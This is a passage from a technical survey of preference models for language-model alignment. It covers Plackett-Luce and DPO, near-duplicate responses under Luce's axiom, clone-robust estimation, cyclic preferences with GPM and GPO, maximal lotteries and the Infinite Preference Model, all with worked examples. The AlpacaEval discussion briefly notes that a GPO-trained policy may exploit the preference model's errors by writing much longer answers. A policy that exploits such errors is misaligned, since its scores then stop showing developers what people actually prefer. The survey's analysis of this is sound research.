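Plackett-Luce beats DPO in every row, though on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO was slightly ahead with clean labels (0.298 against 0.288). The robust loss performs slightly worse on clean data and helps most when every list has the wrong response in first place. It needs careful tuning, because with ρ = 0.10 it did worse than plain Plackett-Luce in nine of the ten conditions across the two models.

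Wu and colleagues also tried online training, in which the current policy generates the responses and a reward model ranks them. They measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Without the robust term, ranking four responses instead of two lowered the win rate from 7.8 to 5.9 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 25.0 to 23.8 per cent on Qwen3-8B. With the best setting of ρ, the win rates for four responses rose to 10.5 and 28.9 per cent. But training on two responses with the same settings gave 10.2 and 27.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the robust term rather than the longer lists.

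## Near-duplicate responses and models that allow for them

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models satisfy Luce's choice axiom, so adding a response to a list leaves the odds between the others unchanged. This assumption is reasonable when the responses are quite different. But language models often give the same answer in several wordings, which split the votes of the people who like that answer.

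### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom in 1959. With P(y | S) again the chance of picking y from a set S, it requires that for any two responses y and y′, and any sets S and T that contain both,

P(y | S) / P(y′ | S) = P(y | T) / P(y′ | T)

Every softmax of rewards, which exponentiates each reward and divides by the sum of the exponentials over S, obeys this axiom. In the ratio P(y | S) / P(y′ | S), the sum cancels and leaves exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), which does not depend on S. This is true whether S is a pair, a list or the whole response space, as long as the sum is finite.

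*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a model that guesses people's favourite pets. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time and have equal rewards. If "feline" is added as a third option, it has the same reward because it means the same as "cat". The softmax then gives each word a probability of 1/3, so the probability of "dog" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although nobody's taste has changed. Dog lovers would still pick "dog", and cat lovers would split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

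Almost any response can be paraphrased. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a language model tends to concentrate on a few distinct answers, each with many possible wordings. The number of versions of each answer that annotators see therefore depends partly on how developers sample and filter responses. If the whole response space consists of one answer with ten wordings and another with a thousand, all with equal rewards, a softmax gives the second answer 99 per cent of the probability.

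### The dichotomy model

Xu and colleagues study how near-duplicate responses affect training, using what they call a dichotomy model. The model has two categories of response and two types of people, each favouring one category. Each person gets a reward of 1 from any response in their favoured category and 0 from any other, and picks at random among the responses they favour. Suppose a share p of people favour category 1, and a list holds n₁ responses from category 1 and n₂ from category 2. Each category 1 response is then chosen with probability p/n₁, and each category 2 response with probability (1 − p)/n₂.

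If every list has this composition, a softmax with one reward per category fits the choices best when

r₁ − r₂ = log[p/(1 − p)] − log(n₁/n₂)

The term log[p/(1 − p)] is the gap that pairwise comparisons would give. The term log(n₁/n₂) is an error caused by the number of paraphrases. If p = 0.6 and there are two responses from category 1 and one from category 2, the gap is 0.405 − 0.693 = −0.288, so the response that 40 per cent of people favour gets a higher reward than the two that 60 per cent favour.

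Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. The reference policy usually generates the lists, and the more of the popular responses it includes, the lower the reward each one earns. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for lists of three or more responses sampled from the reference policy, category 2 gets the higher reward if p is below category 1's average share of the places on lists that contain both categories. In their simulations, p was 0.6 and the reference policy generated category 1 responses 80 per cent of the time, which makes that average share 0.663 for lists of four. With enough data, both DPO and reward learning followed by policy optimisation produced policies that nearly always generated category 1 responses after training on pairs, and category 2 responses after training on longer lists.

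The switch is so complete partly because Xu and colleagues multiply the reward by the size of the dataset, which has the same effect as shrinking β as the data grow. With β fixed at 1, a gap of −0.288 would still move the policy in the wrong direction, but it would raise the probability of category 2 only from 20 to 25 per cent.

### A test on generated text

Xu and colleagues then built reward models on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained them on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator and was told to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, and the other had 800 lists of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

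The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both formats. Under Luce's axiom, adding two more informative answers should have cut the concise answer's share from 30 to 12.5 per cent. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of 1,000 test pairs, while the one trained on lists picked it in less than half. The formula above predicts this reversal, since log(7/3) − log 3 = −0.251. However, the three-to-one lists were chosen to expose the problem, and the error term would be zero with two answers of each kind.

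Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice from a list into several pairwise choices might be more robust, but that depends on how developers form the pairs. Suppose a list has one concise answer and three informative ones, and developers pair the chosen answer with each of the other three. A concise choice then produces three wins over informative answers, while an informative choice produces only one win over the concise answer. If 30 of every 100 choices favour the concise answer, it wins 90 of the 160 pairs that contain both kinds of answer, or 56 per cent. Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoids this problem. If annotators rank every answer of their favoured kind first, the concise answer wins 30 per cent of the mixed pairs.

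### Nested logit and mixtures

The classical remedy in economics is the nested logit model. The modeller sorts the options into groups of similar ones, called nests, and gives each nest k a parameter λ_k, above 0 and at most 1. The chance of picking y is the chance of picking its nest times the chance of picking y within that nest:

P(k) = V_k^(λ_k) / Σ_l V_l^(λ_l)

P(y | k) = exp(r(x, y)/λ_k) / V_k

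where V_k = Σ_{y′ in k} exp(r(x, y′)/λ_k)

When every λ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax. As λ_k gets closer to 0, extra copies add less to the nest's total share. If "cat" and "feline" form a nest and all rewards are zero, the probability of choosing "dog" is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is 0.333 for λ = 1, 0.414 for λ = 0.5, and close to 0.5 when λ is close to 0.

The modeller has to know in advance which options belong together. That is feasible for a survey about cars and buses, but each prompt has its own responses and would need its own nests. Similarity between texts is also a matter of degree, and a response can share its conclusion with one text and its examples with another. The modeller also has to estimate λ from data, and comparisons between nests alone can't determine it, because the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry for two responses in different nests, whatever the value of λ. Within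 a nest, the formula divides the reward difference by λ, so the modeller needs both kinds of comparison.

A model can also give each type of person their own softmax and average the resulting probabilities. Each person then obeys Luce's axiom, but the population as a whole may not. If half the people score "dog" four units above the other words and half score it four units below, adding "feline" lowers the probability of choosing "dog" only from 0.5 to 0.487.

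A mixture model doesn't require nests, but developers have to identify the types. With only one comparison per person, they can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that developers can identify the types from two comparisons per person under some structural conditions, or by asking people to choose the best of three responses. Longer lists can therefore be more informative than pairs if the model allows for different tastes.

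### When pairwise data hide the problem

In the dichotomy model, category 1 wins 60 per cent of mixed pairs and responses in the same category tie. Bradley-Terry rewards fit these frequencies exactly, however many paraphrases there are. More generally, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that if one annotator makes all the choices and follows the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards given enough comparisons of every pair, so duplicates do no harm in that case.

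The penalised objective doesn't favour an answer for having many wordings. If several paraphrases with the same reward split the reference probability that one response had, their total probability under the optimal policy π* is the same as before. DPO keeps this property because its log-ratio reward divides by the reference probability.

Near-duplicates distort some other losses even on pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a policy reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the log of the policy's own probability as the reward. If people prefer category 1 to category 2 by 60 to 40, each category 1 response should then be 1.5 times as likely as each category 2 response. With ten responses in category 1 and m in category 2, the total probability of category 1 is 15/(15 + m), ignoring the penalty. This is 0.6 for m = 10 but 0.13 for m = 100.

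Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which also compares raw probabilities. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one. They infer this from the theory and did not measure it.

### Two meanings of independence

Pairwise data don't protect the reward model when people disagree in ways that Bradley-Terry rewards can't fit. Debate about this is confusing because "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) has two meanings. In choice theory, it is another name for Luce's axiom, which says that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In voting theory, it means that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot!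 Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that RLHF satisfies the choice version but violates the voting version.

In their example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three people rank blue above red above green. If only red and blue are available, blue wins three to two. With green included, red wins seven individual comparisons and blue wins six. Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, so it gives red the higher reward.

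Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and 2,048 synthetic comparisons. After RLHF without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the model almost always answered "blue" when there were two colours and "red" when there were three. When trained towards a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random, it answered "blue" in both cases.

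Red and green are clones in voting theory because no voter ranks another option between them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) argues that a voting rule that clones cannot affect would also prevent failures that other researchers had attributed to Luce's axiom.

### Clone-robust estimation

Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea of clones to text by representing each response as a point in space, for example with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, that these rewards are similar for nearby responses, and that the recorded win rates match those of the population.

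Under their definition, a method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and the rewards of the two near-copies differ by at most δ.

Standard maximum likelihood fails this test even when the responses are exact copies and training includes a small penalty on large rewards. In the proof, 40 per cent of annotators rank the responses a, b, c; 30 per cent rank them c, a, b; and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

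| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.478 |

Adding a copy of c makes every comparison with c count twice. This raises the reward of b, which usually beats c, and lowers the reward of a, which usually loses to c. As a result, b has the highest reward instead of a.

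The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. The weight w(y) is the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted estimator minimises

−Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y beats y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and λ now sets the size of the penalty on large rewards. In the example, if a, b and c start with weights of 1/3 and the two copies of c split its weight, the averages return to 0.530, 0.500 and 0.470.

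Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust to approximate clones under their assumptions. It ranks responses by their weighted average win rate and matches the standard estimator when all the weights are equal. It doesn't satisfy the voting version of IIA. For example, red still wins if red, green and blue have equal weights. Halpern and colleagues add that the weights depend on the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space, so developers still have to decide what counts as close, even though they no longer have to find duplicates.

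To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator, whose preferences formed the same cycle as in the proof. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which served as near-duplicates of the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

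Adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, but the average rewards stayed about the same with the weighted estimator. The theorem assumes enough comparisons of every pair, but the method worked here even though each description appeared in only one comparison. However, Procaccia and colleagues designed the annotators and the duplicates to cause problems, and they caution that the test does not show how often clones do so in practice.

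## Preference cycles: the General Preference Model

In the example with the copied response, most annotators preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. Such preferences are intransitive, and no reward function can represent them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces rewards with vectors. Its General Preference Model (GPM) can represent any cycle if the vectors have enough dimensions.

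### Why rewards cannot represent a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability p above 0.5. Rewards that rank A above B and B above C also rank A above C, so they are wrong about A and C.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, rewards can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards must also match the preference odds for each pair.

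To see what Bradley-Terry training does with the symmetric cycle, let d₁ = r(A) − r(B), d₂ = r(B) − r(C) and d₃ = r(C) − r(A). The expected loss on a pair with reward difference d is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − p)d

The three differences add up to zero, so the (1 − p)d terms cancel when all three pairs are equally common. The rest of the loss is convex and smallest when the differences are equal, and since they add up to zero, they must all be zero. The best fit therefore gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts 0.5 for every pair, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99.

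### Vectors instead of rewards

In the simplest version of GPM, response i has a vector with two coordinates, (a_i, b_i). The score of response i against response j is

s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

and i wins with probability σ(s(i, j)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how sharply the probability reacts to the score. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The two win probabilities therefore add up to one, and a response ties with itself. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the score is r_i − r_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

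For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. A response beats everything up to half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything up to half a turn behind. A cycle of three fits if the vectors are 120 degrees apart:

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | 0.866 |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | C | 0.866 |
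| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | A | 0.866 |

At τ = 1, each response beats the next with probability σ(0.866) = 0.70. Zhang and colleagues train with τ = 0.1, which raises the probability to 0.9998.

The full model uses several planes, each with two coordinates per response, and adds up their scores. A small network sets the weight of each plane based on the prompt, so style might count for more in one prompt and correctness in another. With n responses, n planes are enough to reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to skew-symmetric utility theory, which predates language models and extended the standard theory of rational choice to allow cycles.

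GPM needs about as much computation as a reward model. It processes each response once, so comparing K responses takes K passes through the language model, plus some fast arithmetic on the vectors. A model that processes both responses together needs one pass per pair, or K(K − 1)/2 passes. For 5 responses, that is 10 passes instead of 5, and for 100 responses, 4,950 instead of 100. The pairwise model's prediction can also depend on which response comes first, and checking both orders doubles the number of passes.

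Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that GPM with a single plane cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. Everything a response beats lies within half a turn of it in one direction, but a cycle has to go all the way round. They also prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which GPM cannot also represent such a response. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary reward difference to the GPM score.

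### Results on preference data

Zhang and colleagues first tested GPM on cycles that they built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third. Each of four datasets had between 216 and 363 examples and used a different set of criteria. Models based on Google's Gemma-2B-it predicted the preferences with these accuracies:

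| Dataset | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 100% |

A fixed order can match two of the three preferences in a cycle, so Bradley-Terry scores a little above 60 per cent are unsurprising, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as random guessing. The cycles in the test come from changing the criterion between pairs, so the test shows that GPM can learn cycles but not that people have them.

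RewardBench is a more ordinary test that measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, starting from Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model on Skywork data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

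| Base model and experiment | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 dimensions | GPM, 4 dimensions | Best GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 |
| Gemma, retrained | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 80.99 |
| Llama, original | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.90 |
| Llama, retrained | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.14 |

The largest gain in the original experiment is 7.44 points. The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Zhang and colleagues gives "up to 9.1%", which is no longer in the conference version. In the retrained comparison, the gains are only 1.23 and 0.68 points. On Gemma, the retrained Bradley-Terry baseline scored almost five points higher than the original one, while GPM with two dimensions improved by less than one point. Huang and colleagues did not retrain the larger GPMs, which had the best original scores.

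On the newer RewardBench 2, where models pick the best of four responses, GPM shows no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry. With Gemma, Bradley-Terry scored 55.9 per cent and the two GPMs scored 55.3 and 56.4. With Llama, Bradley-Terry scored 70.1 and the GPMs 70.1 and 69.7. The best HRC models scored 57.6 with Gemma and 71.0 with Llama.

### Cycles or flexibility

A model doesn't need to represent cycles to achieve the gain on RewardBench, because each test item is a single pair and a reward function could get every item right. A reward function could also always pick the best of four. Training on cyclic preferences might still help indirectly, for example by teaching a model to represent several aspects of quality, but the benchmarks can't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the models.

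GPM has several features that could help on ordinary data, including extra dimensions, prompt-dependent weights, and fixed-length vectors. Zhang and colleagues varied these features in 16 versions of the Llama model. Scores ranged from 90.2 to 91.9 per cent, and three versions did worse than Bradley-Terry. The design choices therefore made a larger difference than the best version's 1.34-point gain over Bradley-Terry.

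A more flexible model can also fit better when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example that no rewards could fit, C beats B and B beats A 73.1 per cent of the time, but C beats A only 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 0.405. Huang and colleagues use a theorem from game theory that splits any such scores into a reward difference and a cyclic remainder. Each response's reward is the average of its log-odds against all three responses, itself included, which gives 0.468 for C, 0 for B and −0.468 for A. The remainder is 0.532 each for C over B, B over A and A over C. GPM can fit this remainder even though C beats both other responses.

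### Whether real preferences form cycles

According to *REBEL* (2024), cycles can arise when groups with different tastes are pooled, or when people judge different pairs by different features. The classic example of pooling is the Condorcet paradox. It has the same three groups as the copied-response example, but in equal sizes, so each response beats the next in the cycle by two to one even though every individual is consistent. When Liu and colleagues randomly divided a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6 per cent of the divisions produced a cycle.

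Liu and colleagues also prove that as the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. The proof assumes a fixed number of annotators, at least three, whose rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with weights in a bounded range. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. But the theorem is about cycles in the majority votes of a finite panel. Across the whole population, Plackett-Luce rankings give Bradley-Terry preferences, which have no cycles. For any set of responses with unequal weights, a large enough panel would recover the right order. So although the theorem gives good reason to expect cycles in annotations, it is weak evidence for cycles in the population's preferences.

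Zhang and colleagues present two UltraFeedback examples as preference cycles that arise even when the criteria stay the same. In one, the prompt asks for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. They suggest that some evaluators would prefer response A to B for its accuracy, others B to C for discussing the right institution, and others C to A for its thoroughness. These preferences are guesses, not recorded choices, and the reasons differ from pair to pair. The four ratings of each response add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which is an ordinary ranking with no cycle.

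Researchers have measured cycles more directly in the choices of AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had models compare long answers to questions and counted how often the models' choices among three answers formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in models' choices as the result of mixing several consistent orderings, much like those of the three groups in the Condorcet paradox.

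Some apparent cycles in human preferences must be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in 136 of 683 cases (about 20 per cent) from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. Some developers remove cycles before training. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels that form cycles or gives them less weight if they contradict a reward model trained to match human judgements. This is sensible if cycles are mistakes, but it also removes any that reflect real disagreement.

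### Maximal lotteries

If preferences form a cycle, every response in the cycle loses to another, so there may be no best response. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time against any other distribution. At least one always exists. Suppose two players each name a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. If both players draw their responses from a maximal lottery, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

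In a symmetric cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose instead that A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The margins of victory are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In equilibrium, each response has an expected margin of zero against a response drawn from the lottery. For A, this means that 0.8 times the probability of B equals 0.2 times the probability of C. Together, the three conditions give A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. Bradley-Terry training on equally common pairs would give A the highest reward, because A has the highest average win rate, even though most people prefer C to A.

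A response that beats every other by a majority is a Condorcet winner. One can exist even when the responses below it form a cycle, and the maximal lottery always picks it. Liu and colleagues prove that without ties, the lottery always picks the same response only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses.

Linear programming can find the lottery for a short list of responses. For a language model, developers approximate the lottery by training a policy to win against an opponent, as in Nash learning from human feedback. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

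The 2025 colour experiments also included a symmetric cycle of red, blue and green. The policy trained towards a maximal lottery gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy always answered "green". Green was arbitrary because the three colours should have equal rewards, and small training errors decide which comes out ahead. RLHF again ran without a penalty, which made the collapse more extreme. With a penalty and exactly equal rewards, the optimal policy would be the reference policy, which avoids the collapse but reflects the starting model instead of people's preferences.

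### GPO and its normalising constant

To train a policy with GPM, Zhang and colleagues propose General Preference Optimization (GPO). In each round, the current policy π_t writes several responses to a prompt, and GPM computes the average score ŝ(y) of each response against the whole group. The ideal next policy is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(ŝ(y)/β) / Z_t(x)

where Z_t(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) exp(ŝ(y)/β)

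This has the same form as the optimal policy π*, with the current policy in place of the reference policy. Taking logarithms gives

log[π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = ŝ(y)/β − log Z_t(x)

GPO trains the new policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Each term involves only one response, so the constant log Z_t(x) does not cancel as it does in DPO. Zhang and colleagues replace it with zero. They argue that late in training, the policy is close to equilibrium, so the scores are close to zero and Z_t(x) is close to one.

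Skew-symmetry partly justifies this shortcut. Every win within the group is an equal loss for another response, so the average score is zero in every round. But Z_t(x) averages the exponentials of the scores, which makes log Z_t(x) zero or more. When ŝ/β is small, log Z_t(x) is about half the variance of ŝ/β. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to A, B and C from the symmetric cycle. Their scores against the policy are 0.173, −0.433 and 0.260. With β = 1, Z_t is 1.04, so setting its logarithm to zero has little effect. With β = 0.1, Z_t is 4.74, so the shortcut produces target probabilities that add up to 4.74 instead of 1.

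The argument about late training is less convincing when preferences form a pure cycle. Let u be the equilibrium, which gives each response a probability of one third. Its average score against any policy is zero, so putting the exact update into the KL divergence gives

KL(u ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(u ‖ π_t) + log Z_t

The update therefore moves the policy away from equilibrium by the amount that GPO sets to zero. In the example with β = 1, it raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.69. Zhang and colleagues prove that GPO approaches equilibrium, but their theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds and assumes that each round fits its loss exactly, including the constant.

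GPO's equilibrium also differs slightly from the maximal lottery because its scores are log-odds instead of win rates. In the unequal cycle above, it would give C a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.67. When there is a Condorcet winner, both choose it.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using scores from either GPM or a Bradley-Terry reward model. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) after the third round of GPO.

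| Scoring model and judge | Bradley-Terry, raw | GPM, raw | Bradley-Terry, length-controlled | GPM, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 Turbo | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 |
| Llama 8B, GPT-4 Turbo | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 |
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4o mini | 71.68 | 74.78 | 71.75 | 64.52 |
| Llama 8B, GPT-4o mini | 59.17 | 67.48 | 62.63 | 62.51 |

The gain of "up to 8.3%" is the 8.3-point difference between the raw scores in the last row. When the scores are controlled for length, GPM does worse than Bradley-Terry in every row. The GPM policy in the last row wrote answers averaging 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, the GPM policy scored 7.54, below the counterpart's 8.26 and the untrained model's 8.03.

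Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of thorough answers. The policy may instead have learned to exploit GPM's errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training tends to favour whatever responses a preference model overvalues. In a one-round test with a length-corrected version of GPO, GPM and Bradley-Terry had nearly equal length-controlled scores of 45.55 and 45.51 per cent.

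Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SPPO, a similar self-play method that uses win probabilities. After three rounds, GPM beat Bradley-Terry on the length-controlled score by 0.2 points with Gemma as the scoring model and by 0.6 points with Llama. HRC beat Bradley-Terry by 2.9 points with Gemma but by less than 0.1 with Llama.

They also tried changing the balance between HRC's two parts during training. In the first round, their preferred schedule doubles the weight of the reward part and leaves out the cyclic part. After that round, the policies scored 0.6 and 1.3 points higher than those trained on both parts. With the Llama scoring model, the schedule reached 41.9 per cent after three rounds, whereas the reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, reached 38.7. These results suggest that most of the useful signal came from ordinary rankings, at least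 early in training. The two parts are not fully separate, though, because the cyclic part also learned some of the ordinary ranking.

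## One best response among all: the Infinite Preference Model

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability that a response is the best on a list. Hong and colleagues extend the list to every possible response in their Infinite Preference Model (IPM), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The IPM is the preference distribution p(y|x) from the three-response example, where C had a probability of 0.665. It equals exp(r(x, y)) divided by the unweighted sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over all responses y′. Hong and colleagues credit Korbak and Perez, among others, with using this distribution in proofs about the penalised objective, but believe they are the first to train a policy with it.

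### What DPO has to recover

The policy equals the optimal policy π* if and only if its log-ratio reward g(y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] satisfies

g(y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

for every response y, where C(x) depends only on the prompt. Hong and colleagues call this slope-1 linearity, because plotting g against the true reward then gives a straight line with a slope of one.

The formula behind DPO already shows that π* meets the condition, with C(x) = −β log Z(x). For the converse, divide the condition by β and exponentiate it, which gives

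π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) exp(C(x)/β)

The policy's probabilities add up to one, so the last factor must be 1/Z(x), and the policy is π*.

Hong and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry is adequate for training a separate reward model, but they object to using it in DPO, where the policy is itself the reward model.

### A response that nobody compares

In 1957 L. R. Ford showed that Bradley-Terry data determine the rewards only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other. If no comparison crosses the divide, raising all the rewards on one side by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so there are many best fits. If every comparison across the divide goes the same way, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, so there is no finite best fit. Typical preference data fail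 in both ways for each prompt, because one response wins the only comparison and no other response appears.

Suppose annotators compare A and B as often as we like but never see C. The expected DPO loss is lowest when g(B) − g(A) = 1, which makes B 1.359 times as likely as A. Many policies do this:

| Policy | A | B | C | g(A) | g(B) | g(C) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy π* | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | −0.768 | 0.232 | 1.232 | 0.582 |
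| Rarely answers C | 0.420 | 0.570 | 0.010 | −0.358 | 0.642 | −2.303 | 0.582 |
| Mostly answers C | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.900 | −2.650 | −1.650 | 2.197 | 0.582 |

Hong and colleagues prove the general result with the same construction. They start from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, multiply the probability of every response by the same factor below one, and give the freed probability to a response that never appears in the data. The log-ratio rewards of all the other responses fall by the same amount, so their differences and the loss stay the same, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

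The proof requires a response that can never be sampled. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every sequence some probability. With unlimited pairs, every response would therefore eventually appear, and DPO would have a single minimiser. The condition holds if developers cut off unlikely tokens when sampling, and every finite dataset leaves out nearly all responses.

A neural network also can't set the probability of each unseen response separately. To see what DPO does in practice, Hong and colleagues looked at mismatched responses, which answer a different prompt. These responses have a very low true reward, so their log-ratio reward should end up far below that of the rejected responses. After DPO training, it was not much lower. This is evidence against slope-1 linearity, but it doesn't show that the policy generates mismatched responses, because the log-ratio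 reward measures only the change from the reference policy, which already gives them almost no probability.

### The uniqueness theorem

To train a policy with the IPM, Hong and colleagues put the log-ratio reward in place of the true one:

q(y|x) = exp(g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(g(y′))

They then minimise −Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x). This loss equals the entropy of p, which is fixed, plus KL(p ‖ q), so it is lowest only when q = p. Taking logarithms of q = p gives the slope-1 condition, g(y) = r(x, y) + C(x), so the policy must be π*. The loss is 0.832, 2.400 and 1.407 for the three policies in the table, and only the first minimises it.

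The comparison with DPO is uneven, though. The theorem assumes that the developer knows p for every response, including how often people would choose C. In the table, the data for DPO included no comparisons with C. If annotators had also compared C with A or B, the DPO loss would have had a single minimiser too. So the IPM's advantage in the theorem comes as much from the assumed data as from the model.

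### How bad the bad responses must be

The theorem also requires the sum over all responses to be finite. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 sequences of exactly 100 tokens, nearly all gibberish. If each gibberish sequence had a reward m units below that of a good response, their total weight relative to that response would be about 10^450 × exp(−m), which falls to one only when m reaches 1,037. Each further token multiplies the number of sequences by 32,000, so the reward of gibberish must keep falling by more than log 32,000, or 10.4 units, per token for the sum over all lengths to be finite.

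A gap of 1,037 units implies that gibberish would win one comparison in 10^450. No dataset could confirm this. If annotators click on the wrong response once in a million comparisons, the fitted gap is 13.8 units, and under the IPM, good responses then have practically no chance of being the best.

Nearly correct answers cause a similar problem. A 200-token answer has about 6.4 million variants with one wrong token. Unless each error lowers the score by at least 15.7 units, the flawed variants together are more likely to be "best" than the correct answer. This happens because, under Luce's choice axiom, every extra variant takes a share of the probability.

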